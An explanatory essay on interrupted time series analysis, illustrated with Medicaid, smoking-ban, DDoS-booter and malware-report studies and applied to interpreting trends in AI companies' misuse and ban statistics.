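*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the event + error

*Y* is the figure for a given month, and "time" counts the months from the start of the series. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. "Time since the event" is 0 until the event and then counts the months after it. β₀ is the level at the start, and β₁ is the monthly change before the event. β₂ is the step, the immediate jump or drop at the event. β₃ is the change in slope, so the figure changes by β₁ + β₃ a month after the event. The error is the part of *Y* that the other terms don't explain.

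*Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research* (Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues, 2002) gives an example from New Hampshire. In 1981 the state's Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who had been getting at least three, β₀ was 5.14 prescriptions a month and β₁ was close to zero. β₂ was −2.59 and β₃ was too small to distinguish from zero, which means that prescriptions fell by about half at once and stayed down. Eleven months later the state replaced the limit with a $1 charge and prescriptions rose again, which makes it much less likely that the earlier fall coincided with the limit by chance.

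β₂ is easy to misread. In their widely used tutorial, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, originally multiplied β₃ by the time since the start of the series instead of the time since the event. Suppose an event in month 24 causes no jump but makes a count grow by two extra cases a month from then on. The original equation gives a β₂ of −48, which looks like a sudden collapse. The authors replaced the equation in a *Corrigendum* (2020).

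### Why two totals are not enough

Two half-year totals can't determine four coefficients. The rise in the share of riskier accounts from 33.5% to 56.1% would fit a share that was flat except for a jump halfway through the year. It would also fit a steady climb of 3.8 percentage points a month, from 24% to 66%. It would also fit a jump to 70% followed by a steady fall to 42%, in which case things were improving by the end of the year. The difference matters because a rule change could explain a jump but not a steady climb.

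Monthly or weekly figures would show which pattern is right. Wagner and colleagues repeat a general recommendation of 12 data points before the event and 12 after, with at least 100 observations at each point. The 832-account study meets neither condition, since it covers 12 months in total and averages 69 accounts a month.

The method needs enough data points and an early trend that is a good guide to what would have happened next without the intervention. Adding older data can make the estimate worse if the trend was different then. A company whose customers multiplied within a year, as Anthropic's did, may not have a stable trend to extend.

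### Counts, seasons and delays

Most misuse counts tend to grow in proportion to their size and can't fall below zero, so a straight line describes them poorly. Analysts therefore usually use Poisson regression to model the logarithm of the expected count. Exponentiating a coefficient gives a multiplier, so a step of 0.39 means the count rises by a factor of e^0.39, or 1.48. The analyst can also include the number of users each month, so that the equation describes misuse per user. Without this, the estimates would also reflect growth in Claude's customer base.

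Lopez Bernal and colleagues apply this to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They use 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, which ranged from 600 to 1,100 a month. Admissions fell by 11% at the ban, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5% to 13.6%. But Poisson regression assumes that the variance of a count equals its average, and real counts usually vary more. Allowing for this extra variance and for the seasons made the interval nearly twice as wide, from about 5% to 16%. The evidence for an effect remained strong, partly because there were so many admissions.

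Seasonal patterns are a particular problem for half-yearly comparisons. The two halves of Anthropic's study ran roughly from March to August and from September to February, so any seasonal pattern in cybercrime would look like a change between the halves. Each part of the year also appears only about once in the data, so no one can measure the pattern from that study alone. Measuring it usually takes at least two years of monthly figures.

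Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A gang that is active in May will probably still be active in June, so June's figure adds less information than an independent observation would. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested six methods on such data. They simulated 10,000 series for each of 800 scenarios, with six to 100 points per series and the event in the middle. On average, every method estimated the step correctly. But most gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, especially for short series, because they underestimated the autocorrelation.

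With 48 points and mild autocorrelation, the usual test for autocorrelation detected it only 7% of the time. With fewer than 12 points, it never did. Turner and colleagues recommend at least 24 points, and they advise treating borderline results with caution even then. In their reanalysis of infection rates at a hospital that had started cleaning rooms with bleach, all the methods estimated similar drops in infections, but the *p*-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. Depending on the method, an analyst could have reported either a clear success or an inconclusive result.

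Effects can also arrive late or fade. When another Medicaid program stopped paying for drugs it considered ineffective, patients took two or three months to settle on substitutes. Analysts can leave out such a transition or treat it as a separate segment, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues stress that analysts should choose the expected pattern before looking at the results. Those who try several patterns and keep the best fit will often mistake random noise for an effect.

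A new misuse detector may cause a spike in bans instead of a lasting step. Suppose 100 new malicious accounts open every month and stay active until the company bans them, and the company catches 20% of active ones each month. The number of active accounts settles at 500, and the company bans 100 a month. If a better detector then catches 40% a month, bans jump to 200 in the first month, then drift back toward 100 as the backlog clears. Half-yearly bans go from 600 to 838 and then to 611, although the number of new malicious accounts never changes. A reader of those totals might conclude that misuse had risen by 40% and then fallen almost back to its earlier level.

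In reality, some accounts would have lapsed before the old detector found them, and some banned users would open new accounts. Both would keep bans somewhat above the old level after the spike, though the spike could still be the largest part of the effect.

### How large a jump has to be

An event can have a real effect that is too small to stand out from the noise. Suppose a company records an average of 72 cases of misuse a month, close to the rate at which accounts entered Anthropic's study. It changes its detector after six months and continues recording cases for another six. The analyst fits a separate slope on each side of the change.

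If the noise is Poisson, the logarithm of one month's count has a variance of about 1/72. The analyst has to extend the earlier line one month to the event, which gives an estimate with 0.87 times that variance. The later line at its first month has 0.52 times that variance. The standard error of the step is therefore

√((0.87 + 0.52) / 72) = 0.139

on the logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of finding a step at the usual 5% significance level, the step must be 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.389. That is a rise of 48%, or a fall of 32%. The company would often miss a detector change that raised its count by a third.

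The table shows the smallest rise that would be detectable with 80% power if the series were longer or the counts more variable.

| Months on each side | Standard error with Poisson noise | Detectable rise: Poisson noise | Detectable rise: twice the variance | Detectable rise: four times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.139 | 48% | 73% | 118% |
| 12 | 0.097 | 31% | 47% | 72% |
| 24 | 0.068 | 21% | 31% | 46% |

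The variance would be four times as large if every malicious actor had four accounts and the company caught all four together, which is not an extreme case. With six months on each side of the interruption, the count would then have to more than double for the change to be reliably detectable. Autocorrelation would usually make the change even harder to detect.

Switching from monthly to weekly figures lowers the smallest detectable rise only from 48% to 46%. It gives 26 points on each side of the interruption instead of six, but each point contains only about 17 cases. Weekly figures mainly help to separate events that happened close together.

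Dropping the slopes helps much more. If the analyst compares only the average before with the average after, a rise of 21% is detectable with the same 12 months of data. But any existing upward trend will look like an effect of the event. These calculations use an approximation. For planning a real study of counts, *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2019) uses simulation instead.

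### Comparison series

Even a large, well-measured step may have another cause that happened at the same time as the event. Analysts can guard against this with a comparison series that the event should not affect but most other causes would. Wagner and colleagues describe three types of comparison series.

One possible control is a different group of people. After New Hampshire limited prescriptions, a larger share of its chronically ill patients moved into nursing homes. The share also rose in New Jersey, which had no limit, but more slowly, so only New Hampshire's extra increase can be due to the limit.

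Another control is a different outcome for the same people. When researchers studied the effect of no longer paying for ineffective drugs, they also tracked the use of insulin, digoxin (a heart drug) and eye ointments. Use of these stayed stable, so a general change in prescribing or record-keeping was an unlikely explanation for their results.

The third is useful when an event happens everywhere at once. The painkiller zomepirac entered the US market and was withdrawn 28 months later, but some doctors never prescribed it. Those doctors prescribed more of the competing drugs while zomepirac was on sale, probably because of heavier marketing. Without them as a comparison, researchers would have underestimated how much zomepirac reduced prescriptions of competing drugs.

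Similarly, if Anthropic updated only its cyber classifiers, it could use bans for romance scams as the comparison. A growing customer base would tend to raise both counts, whereas the update should raise only the cyber count. However, the comparison series adds its own noise. If the two series are the same size, the smallest detectable rise in the earlier example goes from 48% to 73%.

Another company's misuse figures are a riskier comparison. If a new detector drove hackers to that company's service, the comparison would exaggerate how many had given up.

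### A check against a randomized trial

Researchers can test the method by applying it to an event whose effect they already know. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) does this with Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery. The state had room for more people in the program and drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. Because the draw was random, comparing winners with losers shows the effect of being offered insurance. In the Portland area, winning raised emergency-room visits by 0.101 per person over about 18 months, or 10%.

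Baicker and Svoronos then ignored the lottery's losers and analyzed the 9,612 winners as an interrupted time series. They had 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the lottery, which is far more than usually recommended. They estimated that insurance had reduced visits by 0.280 per person. This estimate was statistically significant, but it was in the wrong direction and nearly three times the size of the true effect.

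The most likely reason is that people tend to look for insurance when they are ill. Visits rose before the lottery, especially during the sign-up period, and the analysis extended that rise into the future. When visits leveled off, insurance seemed to have prevented a further increase. Controlling for flu made little difference. Treating the sign-up period as a separate segment shrank the estimate to −0.069, which was indistinguishable from zero but still had the wrong sign. A simple before-and-after comparison, which ignores trends, gave an estimate with the right sign (+0.037).

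Baicker and Svoronos also describe an earlier reanalysis in which the method did better. It covered trials of nine changes at health facilities, such as computer alerts for doctors. The time series results largely agreed with the trial results in all but one case, and adding a comparison group removed the disagreement there. One difference may be that the Oregon patients put themselves forward, often during a bad spell.

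AI companies' data on malicious users have a similar weakness. Accounts enter the data because their users did something alarming, so an analysis of how banned accounts behaved before and after some event would start from an unusual peak. Counting all new cases each month avoids this, but only if the company did not time the event in response to the count.

As a check, Baicker and Svoronos suggest letting software search for the largest break in the series without giving it the date of the event. In Oregon the largest break came at the start of sign-up, two months before coverage began, which should have warned anyone using the method.

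### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

The closest successful use of the method in cybercrime concerns booters, websites where customers with no technical skill can order distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. These attacks flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. Many of the customers are teenagers trying to disconnect opponents from online games. Police have closed booters, arrested their operators and warned their users.

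In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what this achieved. Their main data came from honeypots, decoy machines that look like the misconfigured servers attackers use to amplify their traffic. When a booter tried to use one, the researchers could record the victim. They also collected the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their sites.

"Booting the Booters" fitted a negative binomial model, which is like Poisson regression but allows for extra variance, to weekly denial-of-service attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. The model included a trend, the month of the year, and Easter, because attacks rise during school holidays. Under the model, attacks started at about 29,000 a week and grew by 1% a week. The coefficient for the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018 was −0.393, which corresponds to a 32% drop in weekly attacks.

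*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a later and larger campaign, in which police seized domains in two waves. The study used two sets of honeypot data, records from the security company Netscout and the booters' own totals. The table combines the results of the two studies.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
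| December 2017: sentencing of a man involved with the vDOS booter | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other events | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 domains | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 domains | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
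| May 2023: police seize 13 more domains | Minimal | – |

For 2016–2019, Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and then matched those periods to events, which is the reverse of what Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend. This probably makes the drops look larger than they were, because the boundaries of each period were set to fit the data.

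The matches are unlikely to be coincidences. The researchers' timeline has about a dozen police actions and court cases in those three years. A drop that began in a random week would have roughly a one-in-four chance of starting within two weeks after one of them, so all five drops would match by chance only about once in a thousand times. But most of these events had no detectable effect, and the researchers conclude that court cases do not consistently reduce attacks.

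Comparing countries can also reveal effects that a global total would hide. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

The study's best comparison was between attacks in the UK and the United States during a British advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google ads warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks had been growing in both countries, with a slope of 5.3 in the United States and 3.2 in the UK. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8 while the British one fell to −0.1. A change that affected booters everywhere could not easily explain this difference. British attacks also began growing again a few months after the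 ads stopped. Other European countries later tried similar ads, with short-term results that Vu and colleagues describe as mixed.

A short window can weaken such a study. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 seizures using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found a temporary reduction, but a smaller one. Collier and colleagues suggest this may be because the analysis covered only October to January and did not account for seasonal changes. Attacks normally rise over Christmas, so a real drop in late December could look small compared with the autumn figures.

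The same researchers, using the same data, found almost no effect from the second wave of seizures in the later study. This makes their analysis more convincing than one that finds an effect for every event. The police had also seized fewer sites in that wave, and all of the affected booters came back, with a median delay of two days. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, two major booters survived both waves.

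The apparent effect of the seizures depended on what the researchers counted. After the first wave, more than half of the seized sites reopened at new addresses, with a median delay of one day, but the new addresses got 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks fell much less and recovered within weeks, so anyone measuring only visits might have thought, wrongly, that the police had nearly destroyed the business.

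These studies worked because the police actions had known dates and each study had at least two years of attack data, recorded weekly or more often. The studies recorded tens of thousands of attacks a week, so chance variation in the counts was tiny. Above all, the honeypots didn't belong to the police or the booters, and a seizure didn't change how the honeypots recorded attacks. If the police had installed better honeypots on the day of each seizure, the results would have been very hard to interpret.

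Even so, the honeypots gradually became less reliable. From March 2019, the booters' own totals kept growing while the honeypot count flattened. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were moving to attacks sent directly from hijacked computers, which these honeypots can't detect. A long series from a fixed detector can therefore become less accurate as offenders change their methods.

### Applying the method to AI misuse

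Anthropic has daily records of its bans, so the frequency of the data need not be a problem. It is harder to deal with rule changes that fall close together. Anthropic's log of rule changes has three entries for September 2025 alone, on the 4th, 15th and 25th. Monthly data can't separate the effects of changes made in the same month. With weekly data, the estimate for the September 4 change would depend on one or two weeks and perhaps 30 accounts.

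The effects of two events are much easier to separate when the events are years apart. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* examines chickenpox in a Chinese city where a second vaccine dose was introduced in July 2014 and pandemic restrictions began in January 2020. The gap of five and a half years made it possible to estimate a separate step for each. But the second step may partly reflect people who caught chickenpox and avoided the doctor because of the pandemic, and a longer series would not remove that problem.

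Another difficulty is that AI companies often improve their detectors because they have found more misuse. Suppose a company records 72 cases a month for four months, then 90 and 108 during a crime wave, and responds with a new detector. Misuse then returns to its earlier level, but the new detector catches 45% more of it, so the company records 104 cases in the seventh month. A straight line fitted to the first six months also predicts 104, so an analyst would find no immediate step and conclude that the new detector had made no difference. In later months, the line would keep rising while the count did not, and the detector would even seem to be reducing misuse.

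Companies can avoid this by scheduling detector updates in advance, or by introducing them in stages. If Anthropic gave a new classifier to its chat users in one month and its API users three months later, each group would serve as a comparison for the other. If each group's series jumped when that group got the classifier, few other explanations would be plausible. A company could go further and randomly choose which accounts get the new classifier first, though the other accounts would be less well protected until they got it.

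Under such conditions, the method can estimate how much a dated detector change raised the count, and analysts can use the result to adjust later figures. It can substitute for running the old and new detectors in parallel, but it is usually less precise. Suppose the estimated step is 50%, based on 72 cases a month and six months of data on each side of the change. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 97%. A later count of 108 would equal 72 under the old detector, but the equivalent could be anywhere from 55 to 95.

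We could also apply the method to the 832 accounts if Anthropic published the share of riskier ones for each month. With about 69 independent accounts a month, the estimate of a step halfway through the year would have a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. If the whole rise of 22.6 points had happened at once, the analysis would have about a 91% chance of detecting it. If clusters of accounts made the variance four times as large, the chance would be only 38%. The date of the jump would help show whether the policy changes or the better classifiers were responsible.

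If the monthly figures rose steadily instead, that would still not establish diffusion. Abilities spread gradually as people try new tools and share what works, and there is no "before" period to compare with. In the equation, diffusion would be part of the underlying trend, β₁, along with growth in customers, turnover among criminals and investigators' growing experience. Extending that trend would mean assuming that further diffusion would have happened anyway.

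The release of a more capable model has a date, so one could look for faster growth afterward. If attackers take months to learn what a model can do, the effect will appear mainly in the change in slope, β₃, which is hard to measure in a short series. With 72 cases a month and six months of data on each side of the release, growth would have to speed up by about 12% a month to be detectable with 80% power, enough to make a flat count double roughly every six months. With a year on each side, the required increase is 4% a month, or 60% a year. Even if growth did speed up detectably, new models often arrive with new safeguards, as Opus 4.6 did, so the change in the count could reflect either the model or the safeguards.

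## What malware trend reports got wrong and how they improved

Security companies ran into these problems long before AI companies did. In 2002, Symantec began publishing half-yearly reports on internet threats, and Microsoft has done so since 2006, according to *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 21* (Anthe, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). Some of their measures depended more on how attackers packaged malware, or on what the companies chose to detect, than on how many people the malware harmed.

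### Counting files instead of victims

Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* counted 212,101 new malicious code threats in the first half of 2007 and 499,811 in the second, a rise of 136%. Later editions counted unique variants instead, and their figure for 2010 was 286 million, about 400 times the total for 2007. AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus software, eventually registered more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day.

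The figure of five new programs a second came largely from altered copies of existing malware. Antivirus software recognized known malware partly by the file's fingerprint, so attackers learned to alter the file automatically. Some of their servers built a slightly different copy for each visitor. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 16* (Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues, 2014) describes tools that encrypt or compress a malicious program to change its code without changing what it does.

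If a gang infects 100,000 computers with the same file, the count of new malware samples rises by one, but it can rise by 100,000 if each victim gets a different copy. Better antivirus software can even raise the count, because it gives attackers a reason to repackage their malware more often. AI could raise it too, since most of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to disguise code or files. A surge in new samples would therefore be weak evidence of a surge in attacks.

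The mix of new samples is also a poor guide to what infects people. In Panda Security's *Quarterly Report Q2 2014*, worms made up 19.7% of newly created malware but only 2.7% of infections. A single family can dominate the total. Symantec's count of new variants rose by 88% in 2017, largely because of one trojan called Kotver, and fell by 63% the next year.

In 1993 Joe Wells started the WildList, which included a virus only if at least two volunteer reporters had found it on real users' computers. This kept out the many viruses that existed only in laboratories and collections, but the list depended on what the volunteers happened to see.

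### How an old program tripled the infection rate

Microsoft could measure infections more directly. Its Malicious Software Removal Tool, distributed through Windows updates, looked for more than 200 common or serious threats and removed any it found. The infection rate was the number of computers cleaned for every 1,000 that ran the tool. In its report on the first half of 2013, Microsoft added an encounter rate, the percentage of computers running its real-time security software that reported any malware. If the software blocked an infected download, the computer counted toward the encounter rate but not the infection rate.

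In the last quarter of 2013, the worldwide infection rate jumped from 5.6 to 17.8 per 1,000, the largest quarterly increase Microsoft had ever measured. The encounter rate also rose, but only in line with its earlier trend. Batchelder and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to a change in what the removal tool detected.

The change concerned Browser Protector, a program that claimed to protect people from browser add-ons but installed more of them. Microsoft had known about it since 2011 and had never seen it behave maliciously. In 2013 researchers found that some versions were secretly installing Sefnit, which let attackers use a computer to click on advertisements for profit. Other versions could be modified to do the same. Microsoft named the susceptible versions Rotbrow and began detecting them, first with its real-time software and then, in December, with the removal tool. The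 tool promptly removed Rotbrow from many computers, where it may have been installed for months or years.

This was a backlog, like the one that a better misuse detector would clear in its first months. But a real outbreak had taken place a quarter earlier. In late August 2013, Sefnit's operators made infected computers join Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The Tor Project's estimates showed more than four million extra users in just over two weeks. Microsoft's daily detections of Sefnit rose from under 700 to around half a million within a few weeks. Yet the infection rate for that quarter was an unremarkable 5.6, so someone using the rate to date the outbreak would have put it in the wrong quarter.

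The new detection also distorted comparisons between groups of computers. In the third quarter, computers that never had real-time security software running were 6.7 times as likely to be infected as those that always did, but in the fourth they were only twice as likely. The gap narrowed because many security products had ignored Browser Protector, which was therefore on protected and unprotected computers alike, and not because security software had become less useful.

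A rough calculation supports this explanation. About 76% of computers were always protected, 20% were protected some of the time (with 5.4 times the risk) and 4% were never protected. For the overall infection rate to be 5.6 per 1,000 in the third quarter, the rates in the three groups must have been about 2.7, 14.4 and 17.8. Adding the worldwide increase of 12.2 to each gives 14.9, 26.6 and 30.0. The rate for computers that were never protected is then twice the rate for those that always were, as Microsoft found, which is consistent with a backlog that was equally common in all three groups.

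The ranking of Windows versions changed too. Windows XP, the oldest version that Microsoft still supported, had the highest infection rate in the third quarter. In the fourth, Vista had 32.4 infections per 1,000, Windows 7 had 25.9 and XP had 24.2. These figures came out in May 2014, just after Microsoft ended support for XP. A reader who took them at face value might have concluded that upgrading from XP was a mistake.

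### What Microsoft disclosed and what readers heard

Batchelder and colleagues explained the cause beside the headline figure and repeated the warning where it affected other comparisons. They pointed to a similar incident, mostly in South Korea, that Microsoft had described two volumes earlier. They also predicted that the infection rate would return to more typical levels as security products cleared the backlog, which readers could check.

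Lemos (2014), in *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception*, correctly attributed the tripling to the programs that Microsoft had added to its tool. *Microsoft report*, a story carried by the news aggregator MacSurfer, instead reported that criminals had more than tripled their use of deceptive tactics. Microsoft's own announcement encouraged that reading with its headline, "Cybercriminal tactics trend toward deceptive measures", as reposted on a Windows forum in *SIRv16*. Even when a long report carefully explains a detector change, the summary that most people read can omit the explanation.

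BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP in last quarter* (2014) explained Rotbrow's role but gave the rates as percentages, so 25.9 infections per 1,000 became 25.9%. The mistake was easy to miss because other companies published figures of that size. Panda Security and Microsoft both reported an "infection rate", but Panda's global figure for the second quarter of 2014 was 36.87%, about 50 times Microsoft's 7.2 per 1,000, or 0.72%. Panda attributed a recent rise in its figure to potentially unwanted programs, which made up about a quarter of the infections it counted.

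Microsoft's denominator was not entirely clear either. Volume 15 defined the infection rate per 1,000 runs of the tool, and volume 16 defined it per 1,000 unique computers. A typical computer ran the tool three times a quarter, so if Microsoft actually switched denominators, that alone could have roughly tripled the rate.

### Did the rate fall again?

Detections of Rotbrow fell considerably after December, as expected of a backlog. But in late March 2014 another program from the same publisher, File Scout, began installing Sefnit, and in April Microsoft began detecting File Scout as well. Microsoft decided that removals of these programs were giving a misleading picture of the past year, so its *Security Intelligence Report Vol 17* left three of them out of most of its figures and included a chart of the infection rate with and without the two main ones.

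Without Rotbrow detections, the infection rate was 10.8 per 1,000 in the first quarter of 2014 and 7.2 in the second. Microsoft later reported an average of 9.1 for all of 2014. These figures are well below 17.8, but they don't clearly confirm the prediction, because leaving out Rotbrow would have lowered the rate even if the backlog had remained. Microsoft attributed the second-quarter decline mainly to Sefnit and another trojan. Even the corrected rates were higher than the rate of 5.6 before the jump.

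The correction also understated the harm, because some copies of the excluded programs had done real damage. Microsoft met the publisher in May and June 2014 and established that rogue developers with access to its code and servers had inserted the malicious parts. Leaving the programs in, however, makes an old installation look like a new attack. Microsoft's chart showed both series, so readers can see how much the results depend on whether the programs are counted.

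### Revised figures that reversed the trend

Volume 17 also gave new encounter rates for quarters that volume 16 had already covered. The table shows every country with rates for the second half of 2013 in both volumes.

| Country | Volume 16: third quarter → fourth quarter | Volume 17: third quarter → fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 32.3% → 38.1% | 43.1% → 36.8% |
| France | 16.8% → 25.9% | 24.2% → 23.0% |
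| Germany | 13.9% → 15.1% | 18.1% → 14.8% |
| Italy | 21.1% → 26.2% | 28.3% → 26.1% |
| Russia | 30.1% → 25.8% | 31.7% → 28.9% |
| United Kingdom | 13.9% → 16.2% | 18.2% → 14.5% |
| United States | 13.2% → 12.0% | 16.7% → 13.0% |

In five of the seven countries, a rise from the third quarter to the fourth became a fall. Removing Rotbrow and the related programs lowered the fourth-quarter figures. The third-quarter figures went up, probably because of a decision to count adware, which shows people unwanted advertisements. Volume 17 lists an adware program called AddLyrics that 3.1% of computers encountered in the third quarter. That rate would have made it the most common threat of the quarter in volume 16, but it does not appear in that volume's rankings.

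Restating the older figures let readers compare quarters under one set of rules, if they took both numbers from the same volume. Someone who took Brazil's third quarter from volume 16 and its fourth from volume 17 would have found a rise of 4.5 percentage points, while volume 17 alone shows a fall of 6.3 points. Readers of AI misuse figures face the same risk whenever a company changes its definitions, and they usually have no revised figures to use instead.

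### Google's zero-day counts

A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not had a chance to fix. Google's Project Zero security team keeps a public list of zero-day exploits that attackers have used. It listed 58 for 2021, up from 25 in 2020 and above the previous record of 28.

In *The More You Know, The More You Know You Don't Know* (2022), Maddie Stone of Project Zero argued that better detection and disclosure explained much of the jump. Apple and Google's Android team, for example, had only recently started using their security notices to identify flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Stone also found that nearly all of the exploits used familiar types of flaws and techniques, so there was little sign that attackers had become more inventive.

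Google has kept revising its counts, and it later combined Project Zero's work with data from other Google teams, including its security subsidiary Mandiant. The total for 2021 nearly doubled as a result.

| When Google published | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 58 | – | – | – |
| July 2023 | 69 | 41 | – | – |
| March 2024 | 106 | 62 | 97 | – |
| April 2025 | – | 63 | 98 | 75 |

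The count rose 67%, from 58 to 97, between the original figure for 2021 and the first one for 2023. In the figures that Google published together in March 2024, it fell 8% over the same period, from 106 to 97. By either measure, the count did not drop back to the levels before 2021. A lasting improvement in detection and disclosure could explain this, since it would raise every later count, but so could a lasting increase in attacks.

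Percentages of exploits can mislead as well. Batchelder and colleagues report that zero-day exploits against Microsoft's products declined after 2011 but made up a growing share of all exploits, because other exploits declined faster. In 2013, only one exploit first appeared more than 30 days after Microsoft had issued a fix. The share of riskier accounts among those Anthropic bans could likewise rise because the number of less risky ones fell.

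### Twenty-four reports on denial-of-service attacks

Denial-of-service attacks allow a broader comparison, because many organizations track them. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 reports from 22 companies, mostly about 2022. It also compared ten datasets from seven observatories, covering 2019 to mid-2023.

They looked at two types of attack. In a direct-path attack, the attacker sends traffic straight to the victim. In a reflection-amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

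Most of the companies reported an overall increase in attacks, but F5 reported a 9.7% fall and Arelion a "dramatic" reduction. The reports agreed more about direct-path attacks, with five showing an increase and none a decrease. For reflection-amplification attacks, two reports showed an increase and three a decrease. Arelion and Netscout, which both reported declines, credited an industry campaign to stop networks from sending traffic with forged addresses.

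Hiesgen and colleagues found that even the most detailed reports did not clearly explain how the companies identified attacks. Some reports mixed absolute and relative figures, so a 500% increase could mean a handful of extra attacks. The companies sell protection against these attacks, and Hiesgen and colleagues were most concerned that some had cherry-picked alarming numbers. AI companies have more mixed incentives. A frightening case can show that their investigators are effective and their models are powerful, but it can also suggest that their safeguards are failing.

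The underlying data from different observatories shared some broad trends. Direct-path attacks increased over the whole period at four of the five observatories that recorded them. Reflection-amplification attacks increased at all five relevant observatories in 2020 and decreased in 2021, which fits the companies' account of the campaign against forged addresses. In 2022 the decline continued at three of the five, while the trend at the other two was flatter.

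Much of the disagreement came from what each observatory was able to record.

| Observatory | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| UCSD and ORION "telescopes" | Stray replies from victims to blocks of unused internet addresses: about 12 million addresses for UCSD and 500,000 for ORION |
| AmpPot and Hopscotch honeypots | Attacks that tried to use one of their decoy servers |
| A European internet exchange | Attacks in traffic that customers had asked it to discard |
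| Netscout | Attacks on the networks of customers who agreed to share data |
| Akamai | Attacks on customers whose traffic passed through its protection service |

The larger telescope could detect attacks about one twenty-third the size of the smallest ORION could detect. The researchers used the same detection software for both, but the results peaked at different times, and their smoothed trends had no statistically significant correlation. Attacks may have been too short to reach both sets of addresses, or some attackers may have deliberately avoided known telescopes. Akamai's direct-path figures declined slightly while the other four increased. Akamai's customers must be able to redirect their traffic through its network, so they are not typical victims.

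Hiesgen and colleagues also checked whether the two telescopes and two honeypots had recorded the same victims. Together they had recorded 28 million distinct targets, counting an internet address once for each day on which an attack on it began. All four recorded only 0.55% of these targets. This figure overstates how much they missed, because telescopes and honeypots detect different types of attack, and few victims suffered both. Comparing the two honeypots with each other is fairer. Each recorded about 56% of the targets that the other did. If they missed attacks independently, each would detect about 56% of attacks, and the two together would still miss 19%. The share missed is probably higher, since some attacks would use types of servers that neither honeypot imitated.

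The researchers sent lists of targets to Netscout and Akamai to compare their findings with private data. The companies checked the lists against their own records and returned only the results. Netscout confirmed 2–6% of the targets each academic observatory recorded, but 20% of those all four recorded, which suggests that large attacks are the easiest for everyone to detect. The four academic observatories together recorded 23% of the Netscout targets in the comparison and 33% of Akamai's.

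The researchers divided each series of weekly counts by the median of its first 15 weeks, so a value of 2 meant twice the starting level. This let the companies share trends without revealing commercially sensitive absolute counts, but it did not correct for growth in customers or internet traffic.

### Which practices AI companies have adopted

The useful reforms were mostly simple, and AI companies have adopted some of them in part.

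| Practice | Example from security reports | AI misuse reporting so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rates with a denominator | Microsoft's infections per 1,000 computers | Anthropic publishes total bans without a matching number of users |
| Two measures side by side | Microsoft's infection and encounter rates | Anthropic publishes bans and appeals, but not attempted and completed misuse |
| Disclosed detector changes | Microsoft's explanation of Rotbrow | Anthropic names some new methods but rarely estimates their effect |
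| Revised back data | Microsoft's and Google's restated counts | Anthropic changed the unit of its child-safety figures without restating the older ones |
| Data shared with outsiders | The target lists sent to Netscout and Akamai | Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 accounts |

A denominator would help most in interpreting the total number of bans. For the 832-account study, it would be more useful to compare the number of riskier accounts per 100,000 active users in each half of the year, alongside their share of the banned accounts. If the rate stayed flat while the share rose from 33% to 56%, the most likely explanation would be that Anthropic was including fewer minor offenders. If both rose, that would not fully explain the change, but better detection of riskier accounts might. A company that wants to keep its user numbers secret could publish an index, as Netscout did.

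Anthropic could now publish two measures, because it blocks some cyber requests as they arrive and finds other misuse only later. The share of users with a blocked request would resemble Microsoft's encounter rate, and the share later found to have received harmful help would resemble the infection rate. The two could still rise together if the same new classifier contributed to both. Rotbrow also counted towards both of Microsoft's measures, but its effect on the encounter rate was much smaller in proportion, because that rate was already around 20%, compared with about 0.6% for the infection rate. This difference helped readers see that something unusual had happened.

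Guru and colleagues acknowledge that detection may have improved, but Microsoft disclosed much more. In Microsoft's case, Batchelder and colleagues named the program, the month and the affected figures, and predicted what would happen next. An equivalent statement from Anthropic would list each classifier update, the number of accounts that only the new version caught, and the share of riskier accounts with those accounts excluded.

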